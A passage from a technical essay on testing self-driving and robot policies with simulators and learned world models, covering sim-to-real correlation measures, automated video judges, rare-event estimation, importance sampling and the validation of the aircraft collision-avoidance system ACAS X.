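The argument works well for exploits that fail at the first real test, such as a robot waiting for a box to jump into its hand, but badly for habits that do no harm on an ordinary day. A car that passes parked vans at 20 centimetres may complete thousands of drives, and even look skilful, before somebody steps out. The first officer of flight 587 had flown for years after the 1997 incident. A colleague had noticed his use of the rudder, but it did no serious harm until it coincided with the wrong combination of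 aircraft, speed and turbulence.

Ordinary tests are especially likely to miss such habits because the situations that world models get wrong are often rare on the road. If a situation arises once in 10,000 drives, 1,000 test drives have only about a 10% chance of including it.

Training can therefore rest on weaker evidence about the simulator only to the extent that later tests cover the simulator's weak spots. A company can improve that coverage by recording which situations the policy encountered during training, especially those outside the validation domain in which it scored highly. Those should be the first cases on the test track. The company can also compare the policy's behavior before and after training, including behavior that no score measures, such as its distance from parked vans, and ask an engineer to explain each large change. If the only explanation is that the simulator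 rewarded the change, the company should re-examine the simulator before putting the car on the road.

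## Whether scores in the simulator predict scores in reality

Asking an engineer to explain every change in a policy's behaviour takes time, and a company may have dozens of versions to judge. A more direct check is to run several policies in both the simulator and the real world, score the runs, and see how well the two sets of scores agree. This agreement is called the simulator-to-reality correlation, and measuring it doesn't require knowing how the simulator or the policies work inside.

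### Three measures of agreement

Let $R_i$ be policy $i$'s success rate in reality and $S_i$ its success rate in the simulator. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}},$$

where $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ are the averages over all the policies. It equals 1 when the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or height. Suppose four versions of the braking car's policy stop in time in 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% of simulated encounters, but in 50%, 60%, 70% and 75% of real ones. The correlation is a perfect 1. A developer who took the best score literally would expect 5 collisions in 100 encounters and get 25.

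Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' places in the order. If the simulator swapped the two best versions, it would fall to 0.8. That seems harsh, because the two differ by only 5 percentage points in reality. Robot researchers therefore often report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) as well:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big].$$

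The last factor is 1 when the simulator puts a pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, MMRV takes the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy the simulator wrongly places above or below it, then averages these gaps. When the simulator swaps the two best versions, the result is (0 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/4, or 0.025. If all the real success rates are within 5 points of one another, MMRV cannot exceed 0.05 even when the simulator orders the policies at random, so a low value can be misleading.

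### Comparisons on real robots

Robot arms are good subjects for this test because their failures do little damage. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) made an early attempt with a system they later called WorldGym. They trained one video model on recordings from many robots and on runs in LIBERO, the simulated tasks from the WoVR experiment. In the first version of the study, they also used LIBERO in place of reality, as the WoVR experiment had. The video model ranked the policies correctly, but it scored actions like those in its training data too low and unfamiliar ones too high. This is a problem because a new policy is likely to take unfamiliar actions.

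Later studies used real robots. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, people judged 8-second runs of a two-armed robot. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a small world model for each task from about 600 recorded episodes, which one person can collect in about six hours. In *Persistent Robot World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) further trained Ctrl-World, an open video model, on its own output so that errors would build up more slowly. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available policies in 4,186 simulated runs and compared the results with RoboArena, a leaderboard of tests on real robots.

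| Study | Policies | Real tests | Agreement | Simulated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics Team | 8 versions of one policy | 5 tasks, over 1,600 runs including altered scenes | Accurate ranking, strong correlation | Too low |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 types, at several stages of training | 4 tasks, 20 starting arrangements each | Strong correlation on all 4 tasks | Slightly too high on 3 tasks |
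| Bardhan and colleagues | 3 | 3 tasks, 5 runs per policy on each | $r$ = 0.822, MMRV = 0.006 | Too high |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | RoboArena leaderboard | $r$ = 0.989, Spearman 0.970 | On a different scale |

The RoboArena comparison is the most impressive of these. Its Spearman correlation of 0.970 means that the simulated and real rankings of the eight policies were almost identical, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight gives 0.976. The comparison took about 100 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Jeon and colleagues also found that the correlation improved as they added runs, which covered more scenes and tasks.

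Bardhan and colleagues provide much less evidence. A success rate of 50% estimated from five runs has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Their scores give credit for partial progress, which reduces the error somewhat, but five runs are still very few. Their extra training improved the generated video in about 98% of paired comparisons with Ctrl-World, but the correlation rose only from 0.796 to 0.822. MMRV fell from 0.053 to 0.006, but with three policies, a change in the order of one or two pairs could account for that.

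Wang and colleagues drew their starting arrangements from the conditions in the simulator's training data, where a learned model should do best.

Simulated scores were too high more often than too low. ProWorld's simulator also overrated bad policies, even after its developers added failures to the training data. One likely reason is that most recordings contain few failed grasps. The Veo simulator's scores were too low, perhaps because it handled contact with small objects badly and sometimes made new objects appear mid-task, which can make an otherwise successful run fail. Because the error can go in either direction, a developer cannot correct a new simulator's scores by subtracting a standard amount.

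### Reconstructed scenes against video models

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged video models less favourably in *PolaRiS*. They scanned six real scenes with a camera, rebuilt them by Gaussian splatting, and simulated the movement of objects with a conventional physics engine. In each scene, they ran every policy 20 times in reality and 50 times in simulation. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene.

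When they ran the policies in Ctrl-World, objects changed so badly on contact that human judges found the runs hard to score, and MMRV was 0.22. They concluded that open video models were not yet reliable enough for testing policies in varied scenes. Traditional simulation also predicted real performance poorly. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% in LIBERO, although they ranged from poor to good on real robots.

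Part of that verdict is out of date. RoboWorld, a newer video model, reached a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena scores, compared with 0.98 for PolaRiS, so video models can now match reconstructions at ranking policies on average. But Jain and colleagues also checked PolaRiS on each scene separately, whereas RoboWorld's figure covers the whole leaderboard. A company that wants the best policy for one warehouse needs the result for that scene. One video model's result also does not carry over to another. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared seven world models on eight tasks in more than 324,000 runs and found that reliability depended on the training data, the design of the score, how the model received actions, and its memory.

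The PolaRiS simulator ranked policies accurately only after the researchers had briefly trained them on its images, using about 350 demonstrations in other simulated scenes. To find out why, they replaced one part of a real run at a time with its simulated counterpart, much as Barbedienne and colleagues recommend for hybrid simulators. Performance fell by about 25% when a policy received simulated images while a real robot carried out its actions, but it did not fall when the motion was simulated and the images were real. The simulated images were therefore the main problem, and the extra training helped policies handle them. A company that uses this method tests a slightly altered policy, so it should either deploy that version or check that the alteration makes no difference on real robots.

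### What a high correlation leaves open

Most of these correlations rest on very few policies. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert $r$ to

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ policies. With six policies and an observed correlation of 0.9, $z$ is 1.47 and its 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 2.60. Converted back, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.99. For RoboWorld's eight policies and 0.989, the interval is 0.94 to 0.998, which is far more informative. Even that assumes that the eight are like a random sample of the policies people will want to test.

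The Veo study also tested which changes to a scene would harm one policy most. The team edited the images to add a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, then built matching real scenes. The simulator ranked the four changes well, with a correlation of 0.86, but with so few points the 95% interval includes zero.

The choice of policies matters as much as their number. Suppose a simulator's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected correlation between simulated and real scores is about 0.97. If that standard deviation is only 3 points, it falls to about 0.51. Researchers tend to test a mixture of weak and strong policies, but a company near the end of development is usually choosing between versions that are almost equally good, so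 a published correlation can be correct and still be of little use to the company.

Correlations that pool tasks need even more care. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reran WorldGym's comparison of simulated and real scores for three policies on 17 tasks, and calculated agreement both for each policy across tasks and for all 51 policy-task combinations together. A simulator can do well on either measure just by reproducing which tasks are hard. If picking up a block is easy for every policy and folding a cloth is hard for every policy, the simulated and real scores will rise and fall together even if the simulated scores don't distinguish between the policies. The ranking within each task is therefore the relevant measure for choosing a policy.

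The relationship between simulated and real scores may not hold for a policy unlike the ones tested. Wu and colleagues warn that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a fault in the model. In the example of the four braking policies, a developer could predict each real score by subtracting 20 points from the simulated one. But a fifth policy that had learned to exploit the simulator by driving close to the vans could score 99% in simulation and do far worse than 79% on the road. Wang and colleagues tested policies that had learned from real data, so their correlation is weak evidence about policies trained inside a world model.

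RoboWorld's test of extreme environments has a related weakness. The researchers edited photographs of robot scenes to look like spacecraft interiors, mine tunnels, disaster sites and other places where testing is impractical, then ran the policies from 746 of the edited images. The scores correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. This shows that the simulator keeps working when the background looks strange. But nobody had tested the policies in a real mine tunnel, and if dust and darkness changed which policy was best there, a simulator that reproduced the ordinary ranking would be wrong.

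Scores for completed tasks also don't measure safety, because a robot that hits somebody's hand while putting a block in the right place still completes the task. The Gemini Robotics Team looked for such behaviour directly. Told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand. Told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors still inside. Both happened again when the team set up the scenes with real props. This is good evidence that a world model can reveal hazards worth investigating. Even an inaccurate simulator is valuable for that purpose, because real tests can rule out false alarms. However, these results don't show how many hazards the simulator missed.

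### Errors of automated judges

Evaluators also have to decide whether each run succeeded. Watching thousands of videos takes a lot of work, so WorldGym and RoboWorld both used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to judge the runs. They gave it the robot's instruction and some frames from each video.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of a policy's runs really succeed. If the judge rejects a fraction $m$ of the successes and passes a fraction $f$ of the failures, the measured success rate is

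$$q = p\,(1-m) + (1-p)\,f.$$

With $m$ at 5% and $f$ at 20%, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time scores 87.5%, and one that succeeds 30% of the time scores 42.5%. The difference between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 45, but the better policy still scores higher.

The order can change when the judge makes more mistakes about one policy than about another. Suppose policy A succeeds 50% of the time, and its failures look so much like successes that the judge passes 30% of them. Policy B succeeds 55% of the time and fails in obvious ways, so the judge passes 5% of its failures. With $m$ still at 5%, A scores 62.5% and B scores 54.5%.

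Quevedo and colleagues found that GPT-4o rarely marked a failed run as a success. However, they checked it on videos from LIBERO and a real robot, which don't contain some of the errors found in generated videos, such as objects that melt when the gripper touches them. Jeon and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores on about 100 generated runs and found that they were about one point too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 5. In some cases GPT-4o reported success or near success although almost nothing in the scene had changed. A judge therefore needs to be validated on videos from the world model it will be used with.

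If a judge scores every policy one point too high, the correlation doesn't change. The RoboWorld correlation also stayed reassuringly high when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o as the judge, with $r$ falling from 0.989 to 0.944, though both judges may make the same mistake.

RoboWorld's scale gives partial credit when the generated video breaks down. For example, a run gets 3 points if the object falls apart when the robot touches it. Scoring runs only as success or failure lowers the Spearman correlation from 0.970 to 0.922. Partial credit seems to help with ranking, but the score no longer estimates how often the policy would succeed. All these comparisons use the same eight policies, so a team that picks its scale this way should confirm the choice on new policies.

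Taking several verdicts from the judge on the same run reduces its random errors but not its consistent ones. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which describes a method for training robots in a world model, takes a majority vote of five verdicts on each run. This would cut a 20% error rate to about 6% if errors were independent across the five verdicts, but would not reduce it at all if the judge always got the same 20% of videos wrong.

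Driving tests can often avoid this problem because a program can detect a collision from the positions a hybrid simulator records, but a world model that produces only video still needs a judge.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

A company can get a better estimate of a policy's real success rate by using a small number of real runs to correct a large number of simulated ones. Suppose it has $N$ simulated runs, and also $n$ pairs in which the same policy starts from the same scene in both worlds. Write 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The combined estimate is

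$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - s_i),$$

where $s'_j$ are the results of the large simulated set, and $y_i$ and $s_i$ are the real and simulated results of each pair. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

For example, suppose a robot arm succeeds in 66% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 pairs of simulated and real runs, it succeeds only in the simulator 8 times and only in reality twice. Across the pairs, its success rate is therefore 6 points lower in reality. Subtracting those 6 points from 66% corrects for the simulator's bias and gives an estimated real success rate of 60%.

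The gain in precision depends on how often the two results in a pair agree. Suppose the real success rate is 60% and the results agree in 90% of pairs, with disagreements split evenly between the two directions.

1. With real runs alone, each result has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The standard error from 100 runs is $\sqrt{0.24/100}$, or 4.9 percentage points.
2. The paired difference is 0 in 90% of cases, +1 in 5% and −1 in 5%, so its variance is 0.10. The standard error from 100 pairs is $\sqrt{0.10/100}$, or 3.2 points.
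3. To reach 3.2 points with real runs alone, the company would need 0.24/0.001 = 240 of them.

Using the simulator saves 140 real trials, assuming the simulated set is large enough for its sampling error to be negligible. With 10,000 simulated runs, the result is as precise as one from about 234 real trials, and with 1,000 it is as precise as one from about 194.

There is no gain if the results disagree in 24% of pairs, because the paired difference then varies as much as the real results do. Beyond that point, the simulator makes the estimate worse. A simulator with the right average but no ability to tell which runs will fail would agree with reality in 52% of pairs, and the 100 pairs would then be worth only 50 real trials. The company can guard against this by giving the simulator a weight $\lambda$:

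$$\hat p_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar s' - \bar s),$$

where $\bar y$ and $\bar s$ are the averages over the pairs and $\bar s'$ is the average over the large simulated set. A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. In the example with 90% agreement, the best weight is about 0.79, which raises the value of the 100 pairs from 240 real trials to about 268. If simulated and real results are unrelated, the best weight is 0 and the company loses nothing except the cost of the simulation. It has to estimate the weight from data, however, and a few pairs may give a poor estimate.

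The method is valid only if the pairs are drawn at random from the same scenes as the large simulated set. If the company chooses easy scenes for its real tests, the correction will be wrong for the hard ones. The company must not tune the simulator on the pairs it uses for the correction, and it needs new pairs for each new policy. It must also score all the simulated runs with the same judge and the real runs with a reliable measurement. Under those conditions, the correction also removes the judge's average error.

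Leaderboard correlations do not show whether the method will help, because they compare the average scores of different policies, while the method depends on the simulator and reality agreeing on individual runs of one policy. A simulator could get every policy's average exactly right, giving a correlation of 1, and still predict which runs fail no better than chance.

The gain also tends to vanish as policies get better. Suppose a car stops in time in 99% of real encounters and 99% of simulated ones, but the real and simulated failures occur in the same scenes only as often as they would by chance. The results agree in about 98% of pairs, but the unweighted estimate is only half as precise as one from the real runs alone, in the sense that 100 pairs are worth 50 real trials. The simulator would improve the estimate only if it agreed with reality in more than 99% of pairs, so it would need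 to predict which real runs fail.

### The evidence from driving

NVIDIA, Waabi and comma.ai have each published part of the equivalent test for cars. NVIDIA ranked several policies in simulation but did not compare the results with real driving. Waabi compared simulation with real driving, but its realism score does not show whether the simulator would rank several versions of the software correctly. Comma.ai tested only two simulator-trained policies on public roads, too few for a meaningful correlation.

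None of these comparisons gives a correlation between several policies' scores in a world model and their scores on the road. Wu and colleagues note that the developers of GAIA-3, another driving world model, list policy evaluation among its uses, but that does not show that its scores are accurate. The robot results make it plausible that a driving world model could rank policies well, but they cannot replace a test with cars, because a robot arm on a table rarely has to predict what other people will do.

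A car company could run a useful version of the test on a track with a soft dummy. It would take perhaps eight versions of its policy, including some it knows are poor and several close to the one it hopes to release, and run each from the same starting conditions on the track and in the simulator. Nearly all the good policies would avoid the dummy, so counting collisions would hardly separate them. The distance left between the bumper and the dummy is a better score because it provides information even when the car stops safely.

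## Whether a simulator can show that failures are rare

A safety claim is mostly about the runs in which a car fails to stop in time, and with a good policy that may happen in only one encounter in a million. The distance between the bumper and the dummy measures how well the car does when it stops in time.

If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

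$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A company that has seen no failures in $n$ trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 1,000 track runs without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A test with no deaths is the most favourable case. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

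Fleets have grown since then, and Waymo's nearly 200 million driverless miles are no longer far from the first figure. But many versions of the software drove those miles, and each change to a policy can introduce new failures. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) reports that Baidu, a Chinese robotaxi operator, calls its world model an "examiner" of safety but still drives each version 700,000 km with a safety operator on board, and releases it only if no dangerous situation occurs. By the $3/n$ rule, a version that passes could still get into a dangerous situation as often as once every 233,000 km. At that rate, Baidu's cars would have gotten into about 1,000 in the 240 million km they have driven without a human operator.

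### Ten billion runs with the wrong answer

A simulator can supply as many trials as a company can afford, which removes the sampling error but leaves the error of the model.

Suppose a car hits the pedestrian in 5 of every million real encounters but in only 1 of every million simulated ones. The company runs ten billion simulated encounters and counts about 10,000 collisions. The standard deviation of such a count is its square root, 100, so the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.98 to 1.02 per million, although the true rate is 5. Running a hundred billion encounters would narrow the interval to between 0.994 and 1.006, but it would still be centered on the simulator's rate. The company would expect 10 collisions a year from a fleet with 10 million such encounters, and the fleet would have 50.

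Even a fairly accurate simulator can underestimate the collision rate by a factor of five. Suppose the gap between the stopped car and the pedestrian follows a bell curve with a real average of 4.42 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The gap falls below zero, meaning the car hits the pedestrian, in about 5 encounters per million. If the simulator stops the car 34 centimetres too soon, the average gap becomes 4.76 metres and the rate falls to 1 per million. Most engineers would be pleased with an error of 34 centimetres on a test track. The bell curve is also an assumption, and a few hundred track runs provide almost no data on the far end of the distribution, where collisions occur.

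The simulation lemma implies the same requirement more generally, since estimating a one-in-a-million rate allows almost no error per step. Pairing simulated runs with real ones can correct a simulator's average, but correcting a collision rate this way would require real collisions. If the true rate is 5 collisions per million runs, 1,000 pairs have only a 0.5% chance of including one.

### Making rare events common

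Even in a simulator, waiting for failures to occur by chance wastes most of the runs. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common and then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of encounter $x$ in ordinary driving, and $q(x)$ the probability with which the test software generates it. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

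where $I_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a collision and 0 otherwise.

Suppose pedestrians step out at the last moment in one encounter in 10,000. The simulated car hits 1% of these pedestrians and no others, so its collision rate is one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million runs to produce 100 collisions. If the software makes half of all pedestrians step out at the last moment, 20,000 runs are enough. Each collision then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, which is again one in a million.

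Importance sampling reaches an estimate 5,000 times faster, but its weights are only as accurate as $p$. If pedestrians actually step out at the last moment in one encounter in 2,000, the true collision rate is five times the estimate.

A poor choice of $q$ can also leave out a whole kind of failure. If the policy also fails to detect people pushing bicycles, but the software concentrates on late pedestrians, the runs may include no bicycles. The estimate will then be too low, and its calculated uncertainty will not reflect the omission. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the cross-entropy method, which refits $q$ over several rounds, each time to the runs that came closest to failure. This helps the software concentrate on failures it has begun to find, but it can still overlook a kind that no early run came near.

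Other methods search for failures without estimating how often they occur. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning algorithm controls the environment and is rewarded for causing a failure through the most probable sequence of events it can find. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied this method to prototypes of the aircraft system ACAS X, and other researchers have since used it on automated driving. When the simulator is learned, the search can also find the simulator's errors, for the same reason that a policy in training does. A world model that sometimes makes a pedestrian appear from nowhere would give the algorithm an easy way to cause collisions.

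In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues combined a search for crashes with an estimate of how often they occur. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments that mattered most, and left uneventful moments out of the training. They also had a model of ordinary driving fitted to recorded traffic, so they could reweight the results to estimate the normal crash rate. They reported that testing became 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The estimated rate still depends on how well the traffic model represents rare manoeuvres.

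In a 2026 follow-up reported by DoNews, Feng's group and researchers at the University of Michigan applied a similar idea to training. They found that safety training can improve a policy in some scenarios and make it worse in others, which they call a seesaw effect. Their method, dense learning, selects the most informative examples and presents them in stages. The seesaw effect also matters for testing, because after a company fixes the failures it has found, its earlier estimates for other situations may no longer hold.

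A learned model can also guide the search for failures, while a simulator whose accuracy is better supported is used to estimate how often they occur. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) pairs an AI emulator with PlaSim, a conventional climate model, in this way. A car company could use a world model to suggest dangerous encounters, then estimate the collision rate in a hybrid simulator whose traffic and brakes it had validated separately.

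### Why a generated accident has no known frequency

The rate of collisions on real roads combines how often each kind of scene occurs with how often the car fails in it:

$$P(\text{collision}) = \sum_k P(\text{scene } k)\; P(\text{collision} \mid \text{scene } k).$$

A world model can help estimate the second factor, but the first has to come from observing the world. Baidu's engineers present several dangerous scenes, including one in which an arguing couple suddenly lie down in the car's blind spot. A world model might generate 1,000 versions of this scene, with a collision in 20. To turn that 2% into collisions per million kilometres, the company would need to know how often people lie down in front of cars.

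The model's own probabilities do not show how often a scene occurs on the road. When an engineer describes a particular scene in words or edits the first image, the scene appears because of that request. Without such instructions, the model tends to reproduce the frequencies in its training videos, which may differ greatly from those on the road. A model trained on posted dashcam clips may generate near misses far too often, because people post footage when something happened in it, while one trained on a cautious fleet's recordings may generate them too rarely.

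Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, altered a simulation of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model that lets a computer calculate how each small change to the starting conditions affects the outcome, and adjusted those conditions until the storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, making it more intense. Emergency planners can use such a storm to test their plans. But because Hakim and Agrawal searched for that outcome, finding it does not show whether to expect such a storm once a century or once in 10,000 years.

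### How engineers validated ACAS X

In one case, aviation regulators accepted simulated estimates of very rare events. Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The older system, TCAS, follows rules that engineers wrote. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up the best advice in a table that a computer calculated.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains the calculation. Engineers wrote a simple model of two aircraft approaching each other. For vertical advice, it tracks only their difference in altitude, their two vertical speeds, the previous advice and the time until they are too close horizontally. The other aircraft changes its vertical speed at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay. The model gives a large penalty for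 a near-collision and a small one for an alert. The computer starts from the moment of a possible collision and works backwards, choosing the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. This took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer.

The table is a policy trained in a simulator. Engineers tested it on encounter models, which are statistical descriptions of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other, instead of relying on that simulator to judge it. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes how Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, built these models from the data of 130 radars across the US.

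1. Software joined the raw radar reports into tracks and discarded tracks with too few reports.
2. For aircraft in contact with air traffic control, it picked out pairs that came close enough for a collision-avoidance system to matter. There were about 1,600 such encounters a day.
3. It extracted quantities such as airspeed, vertical speed, turn rate and altitude, and for these pairs also the angle of approach and the distance at the closest point.
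4. It counted how often each value followed each combination of earlier values, and turned the counts into tables of probabilities.
5. To generate a new encounter, it drew a starting situation from the tables and then drew the changes one step at a time.

The engineers needed a model because recorded near-collisions are too rare to test a system on. The model recombines ordinary behaviour, such as a descent and a late turn, into millions of new encounters. The realism of those encounters depends on which quantities the model links. If it ignored the link between altitude and speed, for example, it would generate small, slow aircraft at airliner altitudes.

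Earlier modellers had mostly chosen these links by judgement. Lincoln Laboratory instead scored each possible structure by how probable the radar data would be under it. For aircraft flying without air traffic control, the best-scoring structure had 9,296 parameters, compared with 16 for a structure with no links and 7,651,840 for one with every link. The comparison with radar tracks also showed that older models were wrong to allow an aircraft only one manoeuvre in each direction of motion during an encounter. Real aircraft often made several, which is harder for a collision-avoidance system to handle.

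The score is a good way to choose between structures, but it cannot show that the best-scoring one generates near-collisions correctly, because the data contain so few of them. Engineers therefore also tested ACAS X on more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert, on simulations of specific procedures such as landings on parallel runways, and on deliberately difficult encounters from earlier stress tests.

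### The risk ratio and the flight tests

The main safety measure counts near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues put the chance that such an event is an actual collision at less than one in ten. Near-collisions are therefore easier to count, and the simulator can treat each aircraft as a point. The risk ratio compares their probability with and without the system:

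$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near-collision with the system})}{P(\text{near-collision without it})}.$$

In the 2012 tests, the ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, a reduction of about 46%.

A risk ratio is easier to defend than an absolute rate. If the encounter model makes every kind of dangerous encounter twice as common as it really is, the probabilities of a near-collision with and without the system both double, and the ratio stays the same. But an error in the mix of encounters can change the ratio. Suppose a system prevents 99% of near-collisions with aircraft that fly steadily and 80% of those with aircraft that turn late. If 10% of the dangerous encounters in the model involve a late turn, the estimated risk ratio is 0.029. If the real share is 30%, the true ratio is 0.067.

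Testing on separate models exposed a problem with landings on parallel runways, where ACAS X gave 2,783 more alerts than TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues traced the excess to the model used to calculate the table, which did not represent such landings. A test on that same model could not have revealed the problem. However, engineers ran each revised table through all four sources and used the results to decide on the next revision, so the final scores partly reflect tuning to the tests.

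Flight data therefore provided an independent check. In two series of test flights, pilots flew 279 scripted encounters, always staying a safe distance apart. Even if all 279 had gone perfectly, engineers could only have concluded by the $3/n$ rule that the failure rate was below about 1.1%. They used the flights to correct and validate the simulation tools, to learn how pilots reacted to the alerts and to find faults. Katz and colleagues explain that the flights were not meant to demonstrate the required level of safety. ACAS X then flew across the US for nine months in ordinary traffic, which revealed that the early-warning logic and the software that tracks other aircraft needed changes. Regulators can also keep checking these systems in service, because the systems broadcast every instruction they give to climb or descend.

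RTCA, the US body that sets the technical standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The simulator was used to estimate the risk of rare failures, and flight tests provided evidence that the simulator's parts were right. This division of work is reasonable, and it worked because the simulator had few enough parts to check.

### How far the precedent reaches

Engineers could fit the aircraft model's 9,296 parameters by counting, but they cannot fit a video world model this way. Five quantities with ten possible values each have 100,000 combinations, and 20 such quantities have $10^{20}$. The aircraft model keeps the number manageable by omitting links between quantities when the data do not support them. A few seconds of video contain millions of pixel values, and nobody knows which links between them can safely be omitted, nor do the video model's parameters show which links it omits.

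Aircraft encounters also lack most of what makes streets difficult. The simulator can treat an airliner as a point with sensor errors added, but a camera-based driving policy may fail because of a shadow across a pedestrian's coat. Pedestrians' reactions to the car also depend on eye contact, hurry and habit.

The two systems also have different jobs. ACAS X is a last defence for when air traffic control and the pilots have failed to keep aircraft apart. If it prevented somewhat fewer collisions than the simulation predicted, flying with it could still be safer than flying without it. A driving policy is the main source of the car's safety, so if the simulator underestimates its collision rate, more people will be injured than predicted.

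Much of the method still applies to a hybrid simulator such as OmniDreams. A company could use its fleet's recordings to build an encounter model for pedestrians, with variables such as the car's speed, the gap between the parked vans, the moment the pedestrian steps out and their walking speed. It could draw encounters from this model, which would give the scenes estimated frequencies, and use the video network only to generate the images. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes sets of aircraft encounters that are generally accepted as standards in the field, and car companies would benefit from shared sets too.

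A simulator can also be used to estimate a risk ratio for cars, for example between a new policy and the one already on the road. Errors in how often pedestrians appear would largely cancel, but errors in the images might not. If the generated pedestrians are slightly too sharp, and the new policy relies more on fine detail than the old one, the simulator will underestimate the new policy's risk relative to the old one's.

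### Storms that the network had never seen

A fully generative model has to produce rare events from what it has learned. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can do this when its training data contain only milder cases. They trained FourCastNet, a global weather forecasting network, on a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2015 after removing every sample with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above. They trained other versions on all the data, or on data with the same number of samples removed at random. They then tested how well the networks forecast 20 storms of the strongest class, Category 5, from 2018 to 2023.

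A cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its centre is lower, and the threshold for Category 5 in these data was 970 hectopascals. The networks trained on strong storms forecast the drop in pressure fairly well, though they underestimated it somewhat. The typical forecast from the network trained without strong storms barely went below 980 hectopascals. When Sun and colleagues started this network from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

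This network predicted ordinary weather and the storms' paths about as well as the others did, so its usual scores did not indicate that it would miss the strongest storms. The random removal rules out the smaller amount of data as the explanation. A driving model trained on very few close calls could fail in the same way. If it started from an image of a pedestrian directly in front of a fast car, it might generate a video in which the pedestrian gets out of the way, because nearly all its training videos continued that way.

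The network could transfer some knowledge between places. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the network still forecast intense storms there, though usually less well than with all the data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found further support in a real event, described in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. In April 2024, 60 millimetres of rain fell on Dubai in 12 hours, almost twice the city's maximum of 33 in the training data. Two of three AI models predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, while the third stayed below the old maximum. Similar storms with as much rain had occurred elsewhere in the training data, and the researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones.

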